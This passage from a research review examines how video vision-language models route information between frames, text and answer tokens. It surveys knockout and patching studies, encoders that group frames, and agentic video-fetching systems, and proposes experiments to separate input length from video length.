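The small loss on LongVideoBench is weaker evidence than the similar result on TVBench, because Kim and colleagues don't report a random-blocking test for LongVideoBench. On TVBench, random blocking lowered the same model's score by 11.4 points. If random blocking barely changed the LongVideoBench score, that benchmark would be too insensitive to show whether the right pathways stayed open.

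These experiments also test long videos more than long inputs. Twenty-four frames from a one-hour video are about two and a half minutes apart. Sampling a ten-minute video at one frame per second would give 600 frames, or 86,400 tokens at 144 per frame. Gou and colleagues used 32 frames per video, so their results don't cover inputs of that size either.

Researchers could test the effects of input length and video length separately. They could first sample 8, 32 and 128 frames from the same short clip, where a change in the result would reflect the length of the input. They could then sample 32 frames from videos of increasing length, where a change would reflect the time between frames or the kind of events in longer videos.

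### Encoders that mix frames

Most of the results so far come from models whose encoder handles each frame separately. *VideoChat3* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model with 4 billion parameters whose encoder instead takes four consecutive frames at a time and lets patches from all four attend to each other. The encoder then pools the four frames into one set of tokens for the language model.

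Blocking attention between frame groups in this language model would leave the exchange within each group intact. With $N$ frames in groups of $T$, the share of frame pairs that the encoder has already compared is

$$\frac{T-1}{N-1}$$

When frames are encoded in groups of four, 43 percent of frame pairs fall within the same group in an 8-frame video, and 10 percent do in a 32-frame video. If one group contained the whole movement of putting on a jacket, the encoder could represent that movement before the language model began. A small loss from blocking attention between groups would then show that the encoder had already compared the frames, not that the model didn't need the comparison.

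Moving the start of the clip would test this, because the same arm movement could then fall within one group of frames or across two. Blocking the exchange of information in the language model should hurt performance more when the movement spans two groups.

Results for Qwen2.5-VL, which merges frames in pairs, suggest that such designs may matter. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost in Zhang and colleagues' tests of frame order.

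| Model | Nearby frames swapped | Whole clip shuffled | Clip reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, video-trained | 3.0 | 20.7 | 45.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, image-trained | 2.6 | 17.6 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 10.4 | 10.9 | 20.6 |

Qwen2.5-VL was the most sensitive to small swaps and the least sensitive to reversal. Swapping two frames within a merged pair could change the motion it represents, which would explain the larger loss from small swaps but not why reversal did less harm. Each model also had its own set of correctly answered questions, so some of the difference between models may come from the questions. Comparing swaps within pairs with swaps of whole pairs would test the merged-pair explanation.

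Li and colleagues released VideoChat3's weights, training code and data. Researchers with enough computing power could therefore train two versions that differ only in whether the encoder processes frames in groups of four or one at a time. This would isolate the encoder's effect, which comparing released models can't do.

### Newer open models and a second route

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, studied Qwen3-VL-4B on still images. They report that the main results also hold for InternVL3.5, LLaVA-1.5 and larger versions of Qwen3-VL. Their work is relevant to the video studies because they compared knockout with patching on the same tasks.

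They asked the model to name an object, give its position relative to another object, or locate a single object in the image. For each question, they ran the model on two images with different answers. They copied the text tokens' states from one run into the other at every layer and checked which image the answer matched. Separately, they blocked attention and measured the change in accuracy in percentage points.

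| Task and images | Answers that followed the copied text states | Last token blocked from the image | Text blocked from the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming, coloured shapes | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Naming, photographs | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relative position, coloured shapes | 98.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 |
| Relative position, photographs | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Location, coloured shapes | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
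| Location, photographs | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

When the model named an object, it attended very little to the copied text states, so its information seemed to come directly from the image. But blocking the last token from attending to the image did not make the model's answers worse. Salazar and colleagues conclude that the text tokens also hold the answer and that the model uses them when the last token can't access the image directly. They also replaced the image with noise and inserted text states from the original run, and the model still named the object correctly in at least 82 percent of cases.

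The video studies concluded from knockout experiments that little information passes directly from the video to the answer. Their results show that the model can answer without this direct route, but not that it normally does.

For multiple-choice questions, the original conclusion may still be right. When Salazar and colleagues listed the possible answers in the prompt, object naming relied more on the route through the text. Kim and colleagues saw a similar difference in video: when they removed the options, the last token took in more information directly.

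In the image experiment, Salazar and colleagues did not patch or block special tokens, such as the markers between turns. These tokens could carry information from the original image to the last token, so some of what looks like a direct route may pass through them. The experiment also puts two sources in conflict, and the source that loses may still contribute when both agree.

*WIRE* lists timestamps written as text among the ways Qwen3-VL represents time. If these timestamps stand between the video frames, they could carry information from an earlier frame to a later one. In these tests, a block that covers only frame-to-frame attention would miss that route, so the block should also cover the timestamps.

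### Models that reason in text first

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the final answer follows many generated tokens, each of which could have taken in information from the video. Kim and colleagues' results on longer replies suggest that the text already written would become an important source of information for the answer, but the replies they studied were descriptions rather than chains of reasoning.

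*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) uses a knockout for still images that suits this case. The knockout lets the model attend to the image for the first $m$ tokens of its reply, then blocks attention to the image from the next token on. The model can still use any image information already stored in earlier tokens.

Researchers could cut off the model's access to the video after it has written $m$ tokens, then raise $m$ in steps and record the final answer each time. If accuracy returned to normal at $m=50$, the model would need no new information from the video after 50 tokens. The model may write different reasoning after the cut, so comparing final answers is safer than comparing the probabilities of individual words.

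This test doesn't show whether the answer depends on hidden states or on the written words. A simple control would be to give the model its original reasoning without the video. If the text contains "the arm goes into the sleeve" and the model still answers "Wear jacket", the text alone is enough to produce the answer. Researchers could then change that phrase to "the arm comes out of the sleeve", this time with the video included. If the answer changed, the written reasoning would be influencing it more than the frames.

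### Systems that fetch parts of a video

Other systems process a video in several steps instead of all at once. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) describes such a feature for three of Google's Gemini Flash and Flash-Lite models. Gemini's standard method takes in one frame per second by default. With the new feature, the model repeatedly chooses which part of the video to inspect, at what frame rate, and whether to load frames, audio or a transcript. In Google's own tests, the feature used up to 88 percent fewer tokens and improved accuracy by up to 7 percent.

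A pathway analysis of the final pass would miss much of what determines the answer in such a system. If the model never loads the seconds in which the person puts on the jacket, attention in the final pass can't recover them. If it loads a transcript in which someone says "put your jacket on", it may answer correctly without using any frames.

The models described so far place the frames before the question, but a system that fetches frames after reading the question could also place them after it. The tokens showing a sleeve could then attend to the word "jacket", a pathway that researchers had no reason to test in the existing studies.

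Outside researchers can't run knockouts or patching on Gemini because Google doesn't give them access to its weights or internal states. They can compare its answers on original and reversed clips, remove the audio, and run the same questions with the standard and the new method. These tests show what the answer depends on, but can't locate the layers where the evidence enters.

VideoChat3 has a simpler loop that researchers can study. For live video, the model first produces a token that marks its state as silence, standby or response. After a standby token, the system gives the next frames up to four times as many pixels. Researchers could force the standby token at moments when the model would have produced the silence token and check whether the answer improves. If it does, the error came from the decision about which frames to process at higher resolution. Otherwise, they can apply knockout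 and patching to the pass that received the sharper frames.
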